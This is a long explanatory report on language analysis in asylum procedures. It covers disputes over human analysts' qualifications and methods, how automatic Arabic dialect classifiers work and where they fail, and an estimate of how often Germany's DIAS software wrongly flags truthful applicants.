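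Fourteen people wrote the fifty reports, and two of them wrote almost half. None knew Arabic or Kurdish, and only one had specialised in phonetics. Verified counted degrees in literature or communication as linguistics. The native speakers had no linguistics degrees, and the same Syrian often assessed both Arabic and Kurdish for applicants from Aleppo, Homs, Daraa and elsewhere. Sprakab used the term "native speaker" even more loosely. Its analyst for the young Kurd who had left Syria at eight came from Armenia, had never visited Syria and knew no Arabic, although the verdict was based partly on a lack of Arabic influence in the applicant's speech.

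The Ghanaians' good score does not generalize to such analysts, because the Ghanaians only had to judge whether a speaker came from their own country. A Syrian from Aleppo who assesses someone from Daraa has to know how people talk in a city where he may never have lived. One analyst for Verified justified a verdict by saying that the speaker's "melody" and way of speaking proved he was "pure Egyptian". The impression may have been correct, but the analyst gave no examples, so no one could check it.

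Verified defended its analysts in *Language analysis still under strain* (2020). It noted that the International Association for Forensic Phonetics and Acoustics had endorsed a role for native speakers, and accused Matras of denying their usefulness while assessing languages that were not his own. The association's 2009 resolution accepts educated native speakers, provided that linguists guide and supervise them. It also stresses the role of linguists with research knowledge of the language, but Verified did not use any. Matras's team did include native speakers, all with postgraduate training in linguistics.

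Both sides want a native speaker and a linguist involved, but they disagree on whether an untrained speaker and a linguist who does not know the language can together do the work of one competent analyst. Wilson's results give some reason to hope that two people can correct each other's mistakes, but nobody in that experiment worked in a pair. Governments have moved towards asking for better-qualified analysts. Britain's chief inspector of borders called in 2020 for a quality threshold that would cover the authors' training in the language they analyse. The IND's *CELIA*, an EU-funded project on language analysis, lists native or near-native competence, linguistic expertise and forensic training as requirements for human analysis. Few people have all three, especially for languages such as Somali or Pashto that scholars have not documented well.

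### Which features count

Verified checked nearly the same features in every case, following the few reference works it cited. For Syrian Arabic it relied on a 1997 atlas. One applicant said he was from Raqqa, where the atlas shows a hard "g" in words that have a "q" in formal Arabic. He usually said "g" but sometimes used the catch in the throat common in Cairo and Levantine cities. Verified counted this against him, although the atlas described rural speakers a generation earlier. He also said "j" where people in Cairo say "g". Verified attributed this to the influence of the Nile Delta instead of treating it as evidence against Cairo.

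In a Kurmanji report, the firm Verified mistook ordinary grammar for a regional accent. Some dialects near the Iraqi border turn an old long "u" into an "ee" sound, and Verified gave *biçin*, "they go", as an example. But the vowel in that verb form is a short "i" in every variety of Kurmanji, so it can't show which region a speaker comes from, as a linguist who had studied the language would have known.

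Even an analyst who chooses the right features has to weigh them, and Verified did not explain how it did so. Matras counted the evidence in one of its reports, on a Kurd who said he was from Qamishli. By the firm's own judgments, 13 of 23 features and 24 of 45 examples fitted his claim, but Verified called his speech "most likely inconsistent" with it.

That count covers only half of the comparison. Verified also judged how well his speech fitted the Kurmanji of northern Iraq and the neighbouring part of Turkey, and found that 10 of 17 features and 24 of 35 examples matched. The share of matching examples was 69%, against 53% in the first comparison, which favoured Iraq. The share of matching features favoured Iraq only slightly, however, and the firm had dropped some features from the second list and added examples to others. "Most likely" was far too strong a conclusion from this evidence.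 Counting is a poor method anyway, because one feature unique to a place can be stronger evidence than ten that several places share.

Hoskin and colleagues did not answer these points case by case. Matras had declined to give them the reports, citing confidentiality and Hoskin's former affiliations, and the Home Office did not release them either. Hoskin's team instead examined the Manchester recordings that Matras uses for comparison. The recordings include no more than two or three Arabic speakers from any one place, and only three from all of Syria. Among the Kurmanji speakers, 78% are men and 69% went to university. Matras concedes part of this but replies that Verified had even less to compare against, usually one emigrant's memory for a whole country, which nobody else could inspect.

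Three recordings are enough to refute the claim that Syrians never say *xarin*, because one Syrian saying it disproves the claim, but they are far too few to establish that Syrians never use a particular form. A small collection like Manchester's is therefore much more useful for showing that a reason for rejecting an applicant is bad than for proving where the applicant is from.

### One explanation or two

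In their reply, Hoskin and colleagues mainly criticize the logic of Matras's approach, which they say effectively tests only the applicant's story and so invites confirmation bias. Suppose an applicant uses a set of sounds that nine in ten Syrians use. If nine in ten Palestinians also use them, the likelihood ratio is one and the sounds don't help an analyst choose between Syria and Palestine, but an analyst who considers only Syria cannot discover this.

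That is unfair to some of his work. In the case of the man from Daraa, he did compare two places and concluded that the combination of features occurred only in southern Syria.

The criticism has more force in the case of a 17-year-old who said he had left a village near Damascus at 13, lived in Egypt for two years and now shared a flat with an Egyptian. His Arabic mixed Syrian and Egyptian forms, which fits his story, but an Egyptian pretending to be Syrian would also mix them. The useful evidence is therefore any feature that is more likely under one explanation than the other. Matras records that the boy put *mu* before verbs, as some impostors do, and started a word with the Egyptian "g" before correcting himself to "j". He allows that these slips may show imitation, but also that a nervous Syrian who thinks he must avoid sounding Egyptian might overcorrect. An analyst who asked only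 whether the boy's speech was compatible with his story could stop before comparing the two explanations.

Critics were also dissatisfied with Verified's method. The firm said it tested the applicant's claim first and looked for an alternative only if the claim failed. If it found in the applicant's favour, it would therefore never check whether another dialect fitted equally well.

They doubt Matras's suggestion that Verified chose Egypt as the alternative for convenience, because its analysts were supposed to pick the likeliest background in each case. Yet all 25 Arabic reports named Egypt, and Matras heard distinctively Egyptian forms in only 11 of the recordings. Unless he missed many such forms, Egypt looks like a default choice in the other 14. In the 11, Verified had heard real Egyptian features, but comparing the recordings with Cairo speech alone could not show whether those features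 came from time in Egypt, imitation or an Egyptian childhood.

### Why two experts so often contradict each other

Verrips, cited by Hoskin and colleagues, estimates that agencies and counter-experts agree in only 30% to 60% of the cases both examine. In criminal cases where experts compare two voices, opposite conclusions are very rare. Verrips's estimate comes from Dutch cases in which refused applicants sought a second opinion, so it does not describe origin analysis as a whole. But when one expert says the recording supports a claim and another says it counts against it, at least one has misjudged the evidence.

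The critics think the two camps mostly answer different questions, because agencies test where the applicant grew up and counter-experts test whether the recording fits the applicant's account. The account can change between the two analyses. One woman told the Dutch authorities that she was an Assyrian Christian from Syria who spoke only Kurmanji. The agency found non-native features in her Kurmanji. The letter instructing the counter-expert then mentioned that she "may have spoken Assyrian in her childhood", and the counter-expert used this to explain her accent and support her claim. In July 2018 a court in The Hague dismissed another counter-report that had started from the applicants' story, reasoning that other explanations are always possible even when speech and story match.

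The court was right that a match does not prove the story, but applicants who change their account have not necessarily made up the new details. They may have had no reason to mention a grandmother's language until someone told them their accent was suspicious. If interviewers asked about family languages, travel and flatmates before the analysis, both experts would have the same facts and later additions would be easier to judge.

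When experts word their conclusions freely, judges find the conflict harder to resolve. Hoskin and colleagues collected the conclusions of a single counter-expert, which ranged from "I think it possible" to "without a doubt" and included a "charitable interpretation" of one woman's local knowledge. Without a fixed scale, a judge cannot tell how much stronger one phrase is than another. A scale alone does not solve the problem, since a Jordanian was judged "definitely" Iraqi.

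The opponents largely agree about money. The British reports cost about £252 each on average, and Hoskin and colleagues want the price at least doubled to pay for better selection of analysts, cross-checks and attention to all of an applicant's languages. They estimate that comparable forensic work would cost £700 to £1,400. Matras thinks that agencies rely on untrained native speakers largely because they are cheap. As an example of thorough work, Wilson describes a criminal case in which a British laboratory and a Ghanaian linguist spent about 200 hours on a one-hour recording of five men discussing a drugs shipment. By contrast, Verified's agreement with the Home Office called for a preliminary result within thirty minutes of the interview.

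## How does software learn what speech to expect?

A dialect classifier, a program that sorts recordings by dialect, learns only from recordings that someone has already labelled, whereas a human analyst learns how Syrians talk through childhood, study or fieldwork. The program contains numbers that describe how the recordings under one label differ from those under the others, rather than rules such as "Syrians say *banadora*". For the program, "Levantine Arabic" is whatever the recordings marked Levantine have in common, which can include incidental features such as the microphone used.

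### Turning speech into numbers

Ali, Dehak and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Dialect Detection in Arabic Broadcast Speech*, built a classifier using i-vectors and statistics on speech sounds, two kinds of measurement that DIAS also uses, according to Verfassungsblog. They collected between 9 and 13 hours of broadcast speech for each of five varieties: Egyptian, Gulf, Levantine, North African and Modern Standard Arabic. They tested the classifier on other clips from Al Jazeera, which crowd workers had labelled by ear. The correct answer was therefore the variety that listeners heard, which may not match where the speaker grew up.

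A speech recogniser first turned each clip into a string of sounds from a set of 36, and the program counted every sequence of up to four sounds. A speaker who often says *mu* for "not" adds to the count for "m" followed by "u". The researchers also counted words from a vocabulary of 55,000. With either set of counts alone, the program labelled about 46% of clips correctly, and combining the two did not help.

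The program also summarised the overall sound of each clip in an i-vector. Engineers start with a general model of speech, built from many speakers, in which 2,048 overlapping clusters represent the sounds people make. For each new recording, the program works out how far every cluster would have to move to fit that speaker. This produces tens of thousands of shifts. Many of them go together, so the program can summarise them in 400 numbers:

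*M* = *u* + *Tv*

Here *u* holds the cluster positions in the general model, and *M* holds the positions that fit this recording. *T* describes the main ways recordings differ, and the program estimates it once from a large collection. The 400 numbers in *v* are the i-vector.

An i-vector reflects everything that shifts the sounds, including the speaker's throat and the recording equipment. Ali and colleagues therefore avoided i-vectors when they checked that their program could tell English from Arabic. The English and Arabic recordings came from different sources, and an i-vector might have separated the sources instead of the languages. For the dialect test, they added a step that kept only the differences that best separated the five labels, which shrank the 400 numbers to four. Accuracy rose from 55.3% to 58.5%.

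Newer classifiers start from a large model already trained on a great deal of speech for another purpose. Elleuch, Saidi and colleagues (2025) describe one such system in *ELYADATA & LIA at NADI 2025*. It won that year's Nuanced Arabic Dialect Identification (NADI) contest, held yearly among research teams. They took Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio, and kept only the part that converts sound into numbers. They left its lower layers unchanged and retrained the upper ones on labelled dialect clips. Another layer averages the numbers over the whole clip, giving some moments more weight than others, and a final layer produces a score for each dialect.

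Training adjusts millions of numbers in such a system until the right label usually gets the highest score, without anyone choosing the features. This works better than counting sounds, but the program cannot identify the specific sound, such as a hard "g", that decided the result, as a human analyst can in a report.

### From scores to percentages

Many classifiers turn their scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose the man from eastern Syria in the invented case gets these scores:

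| Dialect | Score | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Iraqi | 3.05 | 70% |
| Levantine | 2.0 | 25% |
| Gulf | 0.4 | 5% |
| Egyptian | −3.0 | 0% |
| Maghrebi | −3.0 | 0% |

The percentages depend only on the gaps between the scores. If the recording fitted all five dialects badly and every score were ten points lower, the table would still show 70% Iraqi.

The percentages also depend on which dialects are on the list. Suppose the developers added a sixth label for the Arabic of eastern Syria, and his recording scored 4.0 on it. That label would get 64%, and Iraqi would fall from 70% to 25%, even though his speech matched the Iraqi recordings as well as before.

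Uneven training data can also bias the result. *ADI-20* (Elleuch, Mdhaffar and colleagues, 2025) reports that ADI-17, a widely used collection of dialect recordings, contains 31 times as much Iraqi speech as Jordanian. Unless developers correct for this, a program trained on such a collection will tend to choose Iraqi in doubtful cases, because Iraqi was so often the right answer in training.

### The number an official needs

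An official wants to know whether the man's claim is true, and the recording can help only through the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of this speech if the claim is true ÷ probability of this speech if the claim is false

A ratio above one supports the claim, and a ratio below one counts against it. The label "Most likely dialect: Iraqi" gives neither the numerator nor the denominator. To calculate the numerator with a classifier, an analyst has to know which dialects people in the claimed place speak and how common each one is. For each dialect, the analyst multiplies the probability of the recording given that dialect by the share of local people who speak it, then adds up the results. The denominator needs the same sum for the places that false claimants really come from.

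If the developers gave each dialect equal weight in training and the percentages are well calibrated, the man's recording is 70 ÷ 25, or 2.8, times as probable from a speaker of Iraqi Arabic as from a speaker of Levantine Arabic. The share of local people who speak each dialect has to come from another source, such as dialect research.

### A truthful speaker from eastern Syria

Dialect research does not support the assumption that Syrians speak Levantine Arabic. Procházka (2020) writes in *Arabic in Iraq, Syria, and southern Turkey* that the Syrian and Iraqi dialect groups do not follow the national border, and that dialects very close to the Iraqi ones reach into north-eastern Syria. Formerly nomadic people brought another group of dialects from northern Arabia, and it predominates in the villages and most towns between the eastern edge of Aleppo and the Tigris. Procházka and Batan note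 that linguists often class Shawi Arabic, a bundle of such dialects, with the dialects of rural Iraq.

The town of Deir ez-Zor, on the Euphrates in eastern Syria, has an older town dialect, while people in the surrounding area speak dialects of the nomadic type. *Grammaticalization of the verb qāl ‘to say’* (2025) classifies the town's dialect as Mesopotamian Arabic. Software could therefore easily label a truthful man from this region "Iraqi", whether he grew up in the town or in a village. Only a test on recordings from the region could show how often real software does this.

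The table shows how the likelihood ratio for the same recording changes with what the official assumes. The shares are invented.

| Assumption about the claimed place | Assumption about false claimants | Calculation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Syrians speak Levantine | All are Iraqis | 25 ÷ 70 | 0.36 |
| 15% of Syrian applicants speak Iraqi-type Arabic | All are Iraqis | 31.75 ÷ 70 | 0.45 |
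| 90% of people in his district speak Iraqi-type Arabic | All are Iraqis | 65.5 ÷ 70 | 0.94 |
| 90% of people in his district speak Iraqi-type Arabic | Half are Iraqis, half Egyptians | 65.5 ÷ 35 | 1.9 |

An official who expects every Syrian to speak Levantine Arabic would count the recording as evidence against the man, while one who knows the man's district would treat it as almost neutral. If many false claimants are Egyptian, the same "70% Iraqi" result supports his claim.

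Even under the crudest assumption, he is probably telling the truth. If nine in ten applicants are truthful, the odds that he is truthful start at nine to one. A likelihood ratio of 0.36 lowers them to about 3.2 to one, or a 76% chance. With the district's own figures, the chance is 89%, nearly the same as the 90% before the test.

Expecting Levantine can also lead an official to accept a false claim. The software might score a Jordanian who pretends to come from a village near Deir ez-Zor as "80% Levantine", and the official would take this as a match, although few people in that village speak that way.

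A more detailed classifier might distinguish speakers from the two sides of the border, but only if they speak differently and developers have enough recordings from both.

### Labels that do not fit the speaker

DIAS has no label for Sudanese Arabic, so any label it gives a speaker of that dialect is wrong. BAMF says it uses DIAS only on people who speak a dialect the program covers. The Verfassungsblog article objects that staff who already knew the dialect would not need the software. Research collections also leave out dialects. ADI-17 left out Tunisian and Bahraini Arabic, and its successor ADI-20 added them but still lacks the Arabic of Somalia and Eritrea. The 2025 NADI contest had eight labels, none of them Syrian or Iraqi, so its scores don't measure how often software confuses those two.

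A label can also cover quite different varieties. Linguists divide the Arabic of Iraq into two types named after their words for "I said", *qəltu* and *gilit*. Procházka traces the division partly to the Mongol conquest of 1258, after which speakers of nomadic-type dialects, the *gilit* type, resettled most of the country. The older town type, *qəltu*, survived in Baghdad and larger settlements to its north. If most recordings labelled "Iraqi" come from *gilit* speakers, the model may fit a *qəltu* speaker from a northern town poorly.

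According to Elleuch and Saidi's team, treating a country as a dialect is a common working assumption in computing. *Arab Voices* (2026), a survey of Arabic speech collections, found that the collections group dialects inconsistently, so "Levantine" may cover different people in different training sets.

Speech may also fit several labels. In the phrases that Ali and colleagues list, Gulf and Levantine speakers share a word for "where are you?" and one way of asking "how are you?". A clip with only these phrases has two correct labels, so a test that accepts only one will count some correct answers as errors. Their program confused Gulf and Levantine more than any other pair. For written Arabic, *NADI 2024* (Abdul-Mageed, Keleg and colleagues, 2024) changed the task so that a text could have several correct dialects, but the spoken contests of 2025 and 2026 kept one label per clip.

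Persian raises the same difficulty. Mark Liberman, who directs the American consortium that supplies most of the training data for DIAS, told AlgorithmWatch that sharply distinguishing spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto was probably "pretty much hopeless", though he added that he was no expert on these languages. BAMF has since dropped Pashto but still separates Dari from Persian.

### Recordings that do not fit the model

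Even a well-chosen label does not help if the speaker uses another variety during the test. Ali and colleagues looked at how often broadcast speakers switched into standard Arabic. When speakers were expected to use Levantine, listeners heard Levantine in 53% of segments and standard Arabic in 39%. When speakers were expected to use Gulf Arabic, listeners heard it in 41% of segments and standard Arabic in 53%. Television may encourage formal speech much as an asylum interview does.

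DIAS has no label for standard Arabic either, so formal speech must count towards one of the dialects. The models in the ADI-20 study had such a label and most often confused standard Arabic with Algerian, Libyan and Egyptian Arabic. If a program without the label behaves similarly, it could rate a Syrian who tries to speak formally as more North African.

A traditional phone line cuts off frequencies above about 3,400 hertz, while research recordings usually preserve them up to 8,000. Most of the hiss that distinguishes sounds such as "s", "f" and "th" is above the phone line's limit. Developers can reduce the problem by training on telephone speech, but if those recordings come mostly from one dialect group, the program may learn to associate the sound of a phone line with that group.

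*NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026) simulated a very bad connection, but only for transcription. The word error rate was 81% for the contest's unadapted recogniser and 43% for the best team's system. The paper does not report results for the same clips at full quality, so it is unclear how much of the error the connection caused. The results still suggest caution about systems that judge dialect partly from a transcript.

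The benchmarks are harder than the asylum test in one way, because their clips are shorter and contain less evidence. *MarsadLab at NADI Shared Task* (Biswas, Attia and colleagues, 2025), which describes the system that came third in the 2025 contest, reports that clips lasted 4.25 seconds on average. DIAS asks for at least two minutes. Someone can easily talk for four seconds without using a regional word, so scores on short clips probably understate what software can do with a longer recording. However, people who describe a picture use a narrow range of language. They have little reason to say "I said", the phrase that distinguishes the two Iraqi types, or to ask anyone how they are.

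Finally, dialects keep changing after a model has been trained. In Baghdad, migration from the countryside gradually gave the Muslim population a dialect closer to the nomadic type, while Christians kept the older one. War can speed up such mixing, so a model trained on recordings from before 2011 may miss large changes in how Syrians speak. Procházka adds that linguists have done little research in Iraq for decades, so nobody can describe the current speech of mixed cities such as Kirkuk. Verfassungsblog raises the same concern about DIAS, whose training data BAMF last checked properly in 2023.

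### How often classifiers are right

In the 2015 test, Ali and colleagues' best single program labelled 59.2% of clips correctly, and combining two programs raised this to 60.2%. Guessing among the five labels would have scored about 20%. In 2017, the organisers of a similar five-way contest supplied an i-vector program that scored 57.3%, according to *MIT-QCRI Arabic Dialect Identification System for the 2017 Multi-Genre Broadcast Challenge* (2017). Germany introduced DIAS the same year, but neither test evaluated DIAS.

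In the 2015 results, the program was 59% accurate overall, but it would have wrongly flagged genuine speakers and passed impostors at different rates. Listeners had marked 348 clips as Levantine, and the program agreed on 199. An official who expected Levantine and treated any other label as a mismatch would have flagged the remaining 149, a false positive rate of 43%. The program labelled 57 of the 315 Egyptian clips as Levantine, so an Egyptian posing as a Levantine speaker would have passed about 18% of the time. The clips came from broadcasts, the program is old, and official procedures do not treat every non-Levantine label as proof.

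Scores have risen greatly since then, mostly on recordings that resemble the training material.

| Classifier | Possible labels | Familiar recordings | Unfamiliar recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elleuch and colleagues, ADI-20 model | 20 | 94.8% | 62.7% |
| Elleuch and colleagues, 2025 contest winner | 8 | 98.1% | 79.8% |
| Sullivan and colleagues, 2026 starting model | 20 | 81.2% | 28.7% |
| Best entry in the 2026 contest | 20 | not reported | 56.2% |

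The ADI-20 figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of a dialect's clips that the program identifies with how often it is right when it names that dialect. The researchers trained the program mainly on YouTube videos, and the unfamiliar recordings came from television dramas. The program often misidentified Jordanian speakers as Egyptian or Syrian.

The 2025 winner shows how misleading a familiar test can be. It scored 78.3% on the practice clips before its builders trained it further on about 15 hours of material from the contest. Afterward, it scored 98.1% on those clips but only 79.8% on the final test, which used a different kind of recording. The paper gives no final-test score for the earlier version, so some of the improvement may have carried over, but much of it probably came from learning the voices and sound of the practice material.

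In *Saarland-Groningen at NADI 2025 Shared Task*, Abdullah, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) tested a way to prevent this. They used software to re-create each training clip in the voices of four audiobook readers, so that the same dialect came in several voices. Training on the original and converted clips together raised accuracy on the final test from 68.7% to 76.4%. They had added no new speakers of any dialect, so the earlier model presumably relied partly on something other than dialect.

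The 2026 contest was harder by design. Sullivan and colleagues collected new recordings from 18 cities in six countries and told the teams only that all six countries were among the 20 labels of ADI-20, so teams could no longer improve their scores by ruling out absent dialects. The organisers concluded that the task may have been too difficult. An asylum office's job is easier in that all its recordings come from the same procedure, so it can adapt the software to them, but harder in that it seldom knows for certain where the people on its recordings grew up.

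A model that usually picks the right label may still produce percentages that are poor evidence. The first model that Abdullah and colleagues built chose the right dialect more often than the contest's baseline model, 68.7% against 61.1%. But it did much worse on the contest's other measure, which penalises missed dialects and false alarms, scoring 1.136 against 0.342, where lower is better. Its scores were therefore less useful for deciding whether a particular dialect was present, which is the decision a mismatch flag depends on.

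Forensic scientists have a measure for evidence of this kind, the log likelihood ratio cost, which is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for one that provides no information. Each truthful person is scored as log₂(1 + 1/ratio), so a neutral ratio of 1 scores 1, a misleading ratio of one tenth scores about 3.5 and a ratio of one thousandth scores about 10. Each false claim is scored as log₂(1 + ratio), and the final figure is the average of the two groups' mean scores. A system that is confidently wrong about truthful people therefore scores badly even if this happens rarely. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, which reviews 136 publications on systems that calculate likelihood ratios, describes growing support for reporting evidence this way but found no general agreement on what counts as a good score between 0 and 1.

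### What general speech models add

Models built for other purposes contain a good deal of information about dialect. In the ADI-20 study, larger versions of Whisper identified dialects better after training on the older ADI-17 collection, with F1 scores rising from 91.3% for a small version to 95.7% for a large one. A model about the same size as the small version, but first trained to recognise individual speakers, reached 93.2%. The study suggests that recognising voices and recognising dialects are somewhat similar tasks. This similarity also makes it hard to stop a dialect classifier from learning individual voices.

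By 2026, models trained specifically on Arabic had pulled ahead, and five of the top six dialect entries used them. Three of the top five also analysed a transcript as well as the sound. The best of these gave the text a 30% weight, which makes sense because words such as *banadora* are easier to recognise in a poor recording than a vowel is. But Biswas and colleagues warn that transcription discards pronunciation and rhythm, and a recogniser that replaces regional words with standard ones would remove evidence of dialect from the text too.

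All these systems learned from labelled dialect clips before the test, so their scores do not show how well a general audio assistant would do if an official played it a recording and asked where the speaker came from. Because the best entry in 2026 still mislabelled more than four in ten unfamiliar clips, an agency cannot rely on a contest's error rate and has to measure the error rate on its own recordings.

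## How often does Germany's dialect software flag people who are telling the truth?

Between January 2020 and October 2026, BAMF ran DIAS about 108,000 times. Nobody knows how many of the people it flagged were telling the truth, and the government told parliament in 2022 and again in 2023 that it had no error rate for the software. Other figures it has published rule out some answers. They include the number of training recordings, the share of dialects the software recognises and the share of applicants whose claims the result did not support. Most appear in the federal government's (Bundesregierung) written replies to members of parliament from the left-wing party Die Linke.

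### Why Germany wanted the software

BAMF had commissioned reports from linguists since 1998, each based on an interview of about thirty minutes. Linguists wrote 702 reports for 2016, according to the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Spracherkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2018). More than a million people applied for asylum in Germany in 2015 and 2016, so linguists could assess only a tiny fraction of those without papers.

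The case of Franco A., a far-right German soldier who had posed as a Syrian, then embarrassed BAMF. The agency had granted him subsidiary protection, a status for people who do not qualify as refugees but would face serious harm at home. Manzotti names the scandal as one of the pressures that led BAMF to adopt DIAS. But according to the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Akzenterkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (2017), the official in charge of refugee management decided on the project in the first quarter of 2017, and BAMF placed the order on 12 April. News of Franco A.'s arrest broke about two weeks later, so the scandal may have sped up the software's introduction but cannot have been the original reason for it.

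His case is also a weak argument for dialect software. DIAS would probably have caught a native German speaker posing as a Syrian, but so would any Arabic speaker who talked to him briefly. Telling German from Arabic is much easier than telling Syrian Arabic from Iraqi Arabic.

BAMF tried the software in Bamberg from April to July 2017 and extended the trial to other offices in September. By late November, 3,681 applicants from Arab countries had given a speech sample. The government put the error rate at about 20% and acknowledged that it had no settled scientific findings on automatic dialect recognition. It also reported that the trial had shown no unintended discrimination. But BAMF had not compared the results with what the applicants said about themselves, so the trial could not show whether the software wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

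Running the software was cheaper than using a linguist. BAMF spent about €3.8 million on it from 2017 to 2021. In 2021, each test cost about €55, including further development.

### From the telephone to the case file

A staff member at a BAMF office enters the applicant's file number and the number of a telephone in the room. The system calls that telephone, and after a tone, the staff member hands the applicant the receiver. An interpreter has already relayed the instructions. The applicant, who must be at least 14, describes a picture for two to three minutes, and the staff member ends the recording by pressing the hash key.

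The report gives the length of the recording as well as the percentages. Since a new version of the software in 2022, the system has sent the report to the applicant's electronic file once the staff member approves it. Staff previously had to import it by hand, as BAMF explained in its tutorial.

Staff have not always followed the two-minute rule. Members of parliament from Die Linke obtained a report based on a 57-second recording with only 25.7 seconds of speech. The German government replied in 2018 that it had not seen this report and knew of no breaches of the rules. In the same reply, it named too little speech and the small number of stored recordings as the two known sources of error.

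In its *Dienstanweisung für das AVS*, an instruction for staff who register applicants, BAMF says it aims to make asylum decisions more valid by checking applicants' statements better. The instruction describes the test by the dialect software, DIAS, as early, supporting evidence. A linguist's report carries more weight, but BAMF does not order one every time DIAS contradicts an applicant.

### The recordings behind the percentages

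The government listed the training recordings in August 2022, in the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*.

| Language or dialect | Training recordings |
|---|---|
| Levantine Arabic | 6,680 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1,968 |
| Maghrebi Arabic | 1,823 |
| Gulf Arabic | 1,812 |
| Iraqi Arabic | 1,158 |
| Pashto | 5,404 |
| Persian | 1,759 |
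| Dari | 614 |

Half of the Arabic recordings are Levantine, nearly six times as many as the Iraqi ones. Dari, one of Afghanistan's two main languages, has the fewest recordings of any entry. The list doesn't include the length of the recordings or the number of different speakers. A program would learn more about Dari from six hundred recordings of six hundred people than from six hundred recordings of thirty people.

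Nuance, which makes the software, also supplied models of 19 other languages, from Bulgarian to Vietnamese, to help the program recognise speech that fits none of the dialects BAMF is interested in. These models don't cover Kurdish or any additional variety of Arabic, such as Sudanese or Yemeni.

BAMF trained the Arabic models partly on anonymised recordings from its own work. These resemble the recordings DIAS will have to judge, which is an advantage because contest entries did much worse on unfamiliar material. The recordings also need correct labels, which are harder to get. If BAMF labelled recordings by what applicants claimed, false claims would end up in the training data, and if it used DIAS's own verdicts, the software would learn to repeat its mistakes. According to the Verfassungsblog article, BAMF said that trained linguists check the data, which should reduce both problems.

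The government measures performance by the recognition rate, the share of test recordings the software labels correctly. For the Arabic dialects, the rate was about 80% from 2017 to 2020 and rose to about 85% after BAMF first retrained the models in 2021. It reached about 87% in 2023 after another round of training, according to the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*. Dari and Persian, which BAMF added in July 2022, together reached 73%, and Pashto reached 77.7%.

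BAMF stopped testing Pashto speakers in April 2023, although its dialect software, DIAS, recognised Pashto better than Dari and Persian. The government said there were many Afghan applicants and skipping the test would speed up their cases. Die Linke's members of parliament found this odd, because the government had presented DIAS as a way to make officials' work easier. The decision suggests that, for this group at least, BAMF did not think the results were worth the time they took.

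### Why a recognition rate is not an error rate

In 2017 the government reported an "error rate" of about 20%. Since then it has reported a recognition rate and denied having an error rate, arguing that DIAS only gives a hint about an applicant's origin. BAMF (2022) gave a researcher the same answer in response to a freedom of information request. But a hint can be wrong, and we can count how often that happens, however much weight officials give it.

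Manzotti takes the recognition rate to mean that the software is wrong for around 20% of the people tested. That may be right for dialect labels on recordings like those in BAMF's tests, but the false positive rate also depends on how officials compare the label with the person's claim.

Suppose 1,000 truthful Syrians take the test. Of these, 850 speak Levantine Arabic and 150 speak Iraqi-type Arabic, like the man from the Iraqi border in the invented example. Suppose also that the software labels 85% of each group correctly, its overall rate after the 2021 training. It then mislabels about 128 of the Levantine speakers and correctly labels about 128 of the others as Iraqi. If officials expect every Syrian to sound Levantine, they will see a mismatch in both cases and flag about 255 truthful people. The false positive rate is roughly a quarter, although the software mislabels only 15% of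 recordings.

If officials accepted "Iraqi" as a result for people who grew up in eastern Syria, the same labels would produce a false positive rate of about 13% to 15%. The rate would be lower still if officials also disregarded some wrong labels, for example when the correct dialect came a close second. The government has not stated what percentage a dialect must reach before an official records that the report supports the applicant.

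An average can also hide large differences between dialects. If a test contained equally many recordings of the five kinds of Arabic, and the software correctly identified 95%, 95%, 90%, 85% and 70% of them, the average would be 87%. Someone who speaks the fifth dialect would be mislabelled six times as often as someone who speaks the first. Die Linke asked for the figures for each dialect in 2022, and the federal government gave a single figure for Arabic.

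It has also described the source of these rates only as "overall tests", without explaining whether the test recordings came from the same collections as the training data. If they did, the rate for real applicants could be a good deal lower. A test on recordings of the five dialects also cannot show how the software treats someone who speaks a sixth. The Bundesregierung said in 2023 that the report shows "other dialect" or "other language" in such cases, so the software does not have to label a Sudanese speaker Egyptian. That is a better result for him, but it still doesn't support his claim, and an official may count it against him.

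### Working backwards from the flags

In 2022, by the government's count a year later, BAMF ran 29,632 tests, and the result did not support the applicant in 22% of cases. That is about 6,500 people. Some of them had made false claims and others were truthful. The flagged share is the sum of the two groups:

flagged share = *f*(1 − *p*) + *hp*

Here *f* is the false positive rate, *h* the hit rate and *p* the base rate, the share of tested people whose claim is false. The flagged share is known, so anyone who assumes values for *f* and *h* can calculate *p*:

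*p* = (flagged share − *f*) ÷ (*h* − *f*)

If we take the 85% recognition rate at face value, *h* is 0.85 and *f* is 0.15, so *p* is 0.07 ÷ 0.70, or 10%. Of 1,000 people tested, 900 are then truthful, and the test flags 135 of them. The other 100 have made false claims, and the test flags 85 of them. Of the 220 people flagged, 61% are truthful.

If the test flags only 5% of truthful people and the hit rate stays the same, *p* is about 21%. The test then flags about 39 truthful people and 181 others per 1,000, so 18% of the flags are wrong. Both sets of assumptions produce the 22% that the government reported.

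| Assumed false positive rate | Share of all claims that are false | Share of flagged people who are truthful | Truthful people flagged in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 18% | about 1,170 |
| 10% | 16% | 38% | about 2,490 |
| 15% | 10% | 61% | about 4,000 |
| 20% | 3% | 88% | about 5,740 |

The hit rate matters much less. It may well be below 85%, because a correct dialect label does not expose a Jordanian who poses as a Syrian. But if the hit rate is only 50% and the false positive rate is 15%, truthful people still make up 55% of those flagged, against 61% before. Knowing the hit rate would therefore be of little help to an official deciding how far to trust a flag, who would learn much more from *f*.

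If DIAS flags false claimants at least as often as truthful ones, the share of truthful applicants it flags, *f*, cannot exceed the share of all applicants it flags. So on average it flagged at most 22% of truthful applicants in 2022, and less than that if some applicants lied and it flagged them at a higher rate.

All these numbers depend on staff entries. DIAS produces percentages, and a person then records whether the report supports the applicant. The government warned in 2023 that hand-entered data have limited reliability, so it gave no absolute numbers.

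### The same software, very different results

The government broke the outcomes down by nationality for 2020, 2021 and the first half of 2022. The table shows the percentage of results that did not support the applicant.

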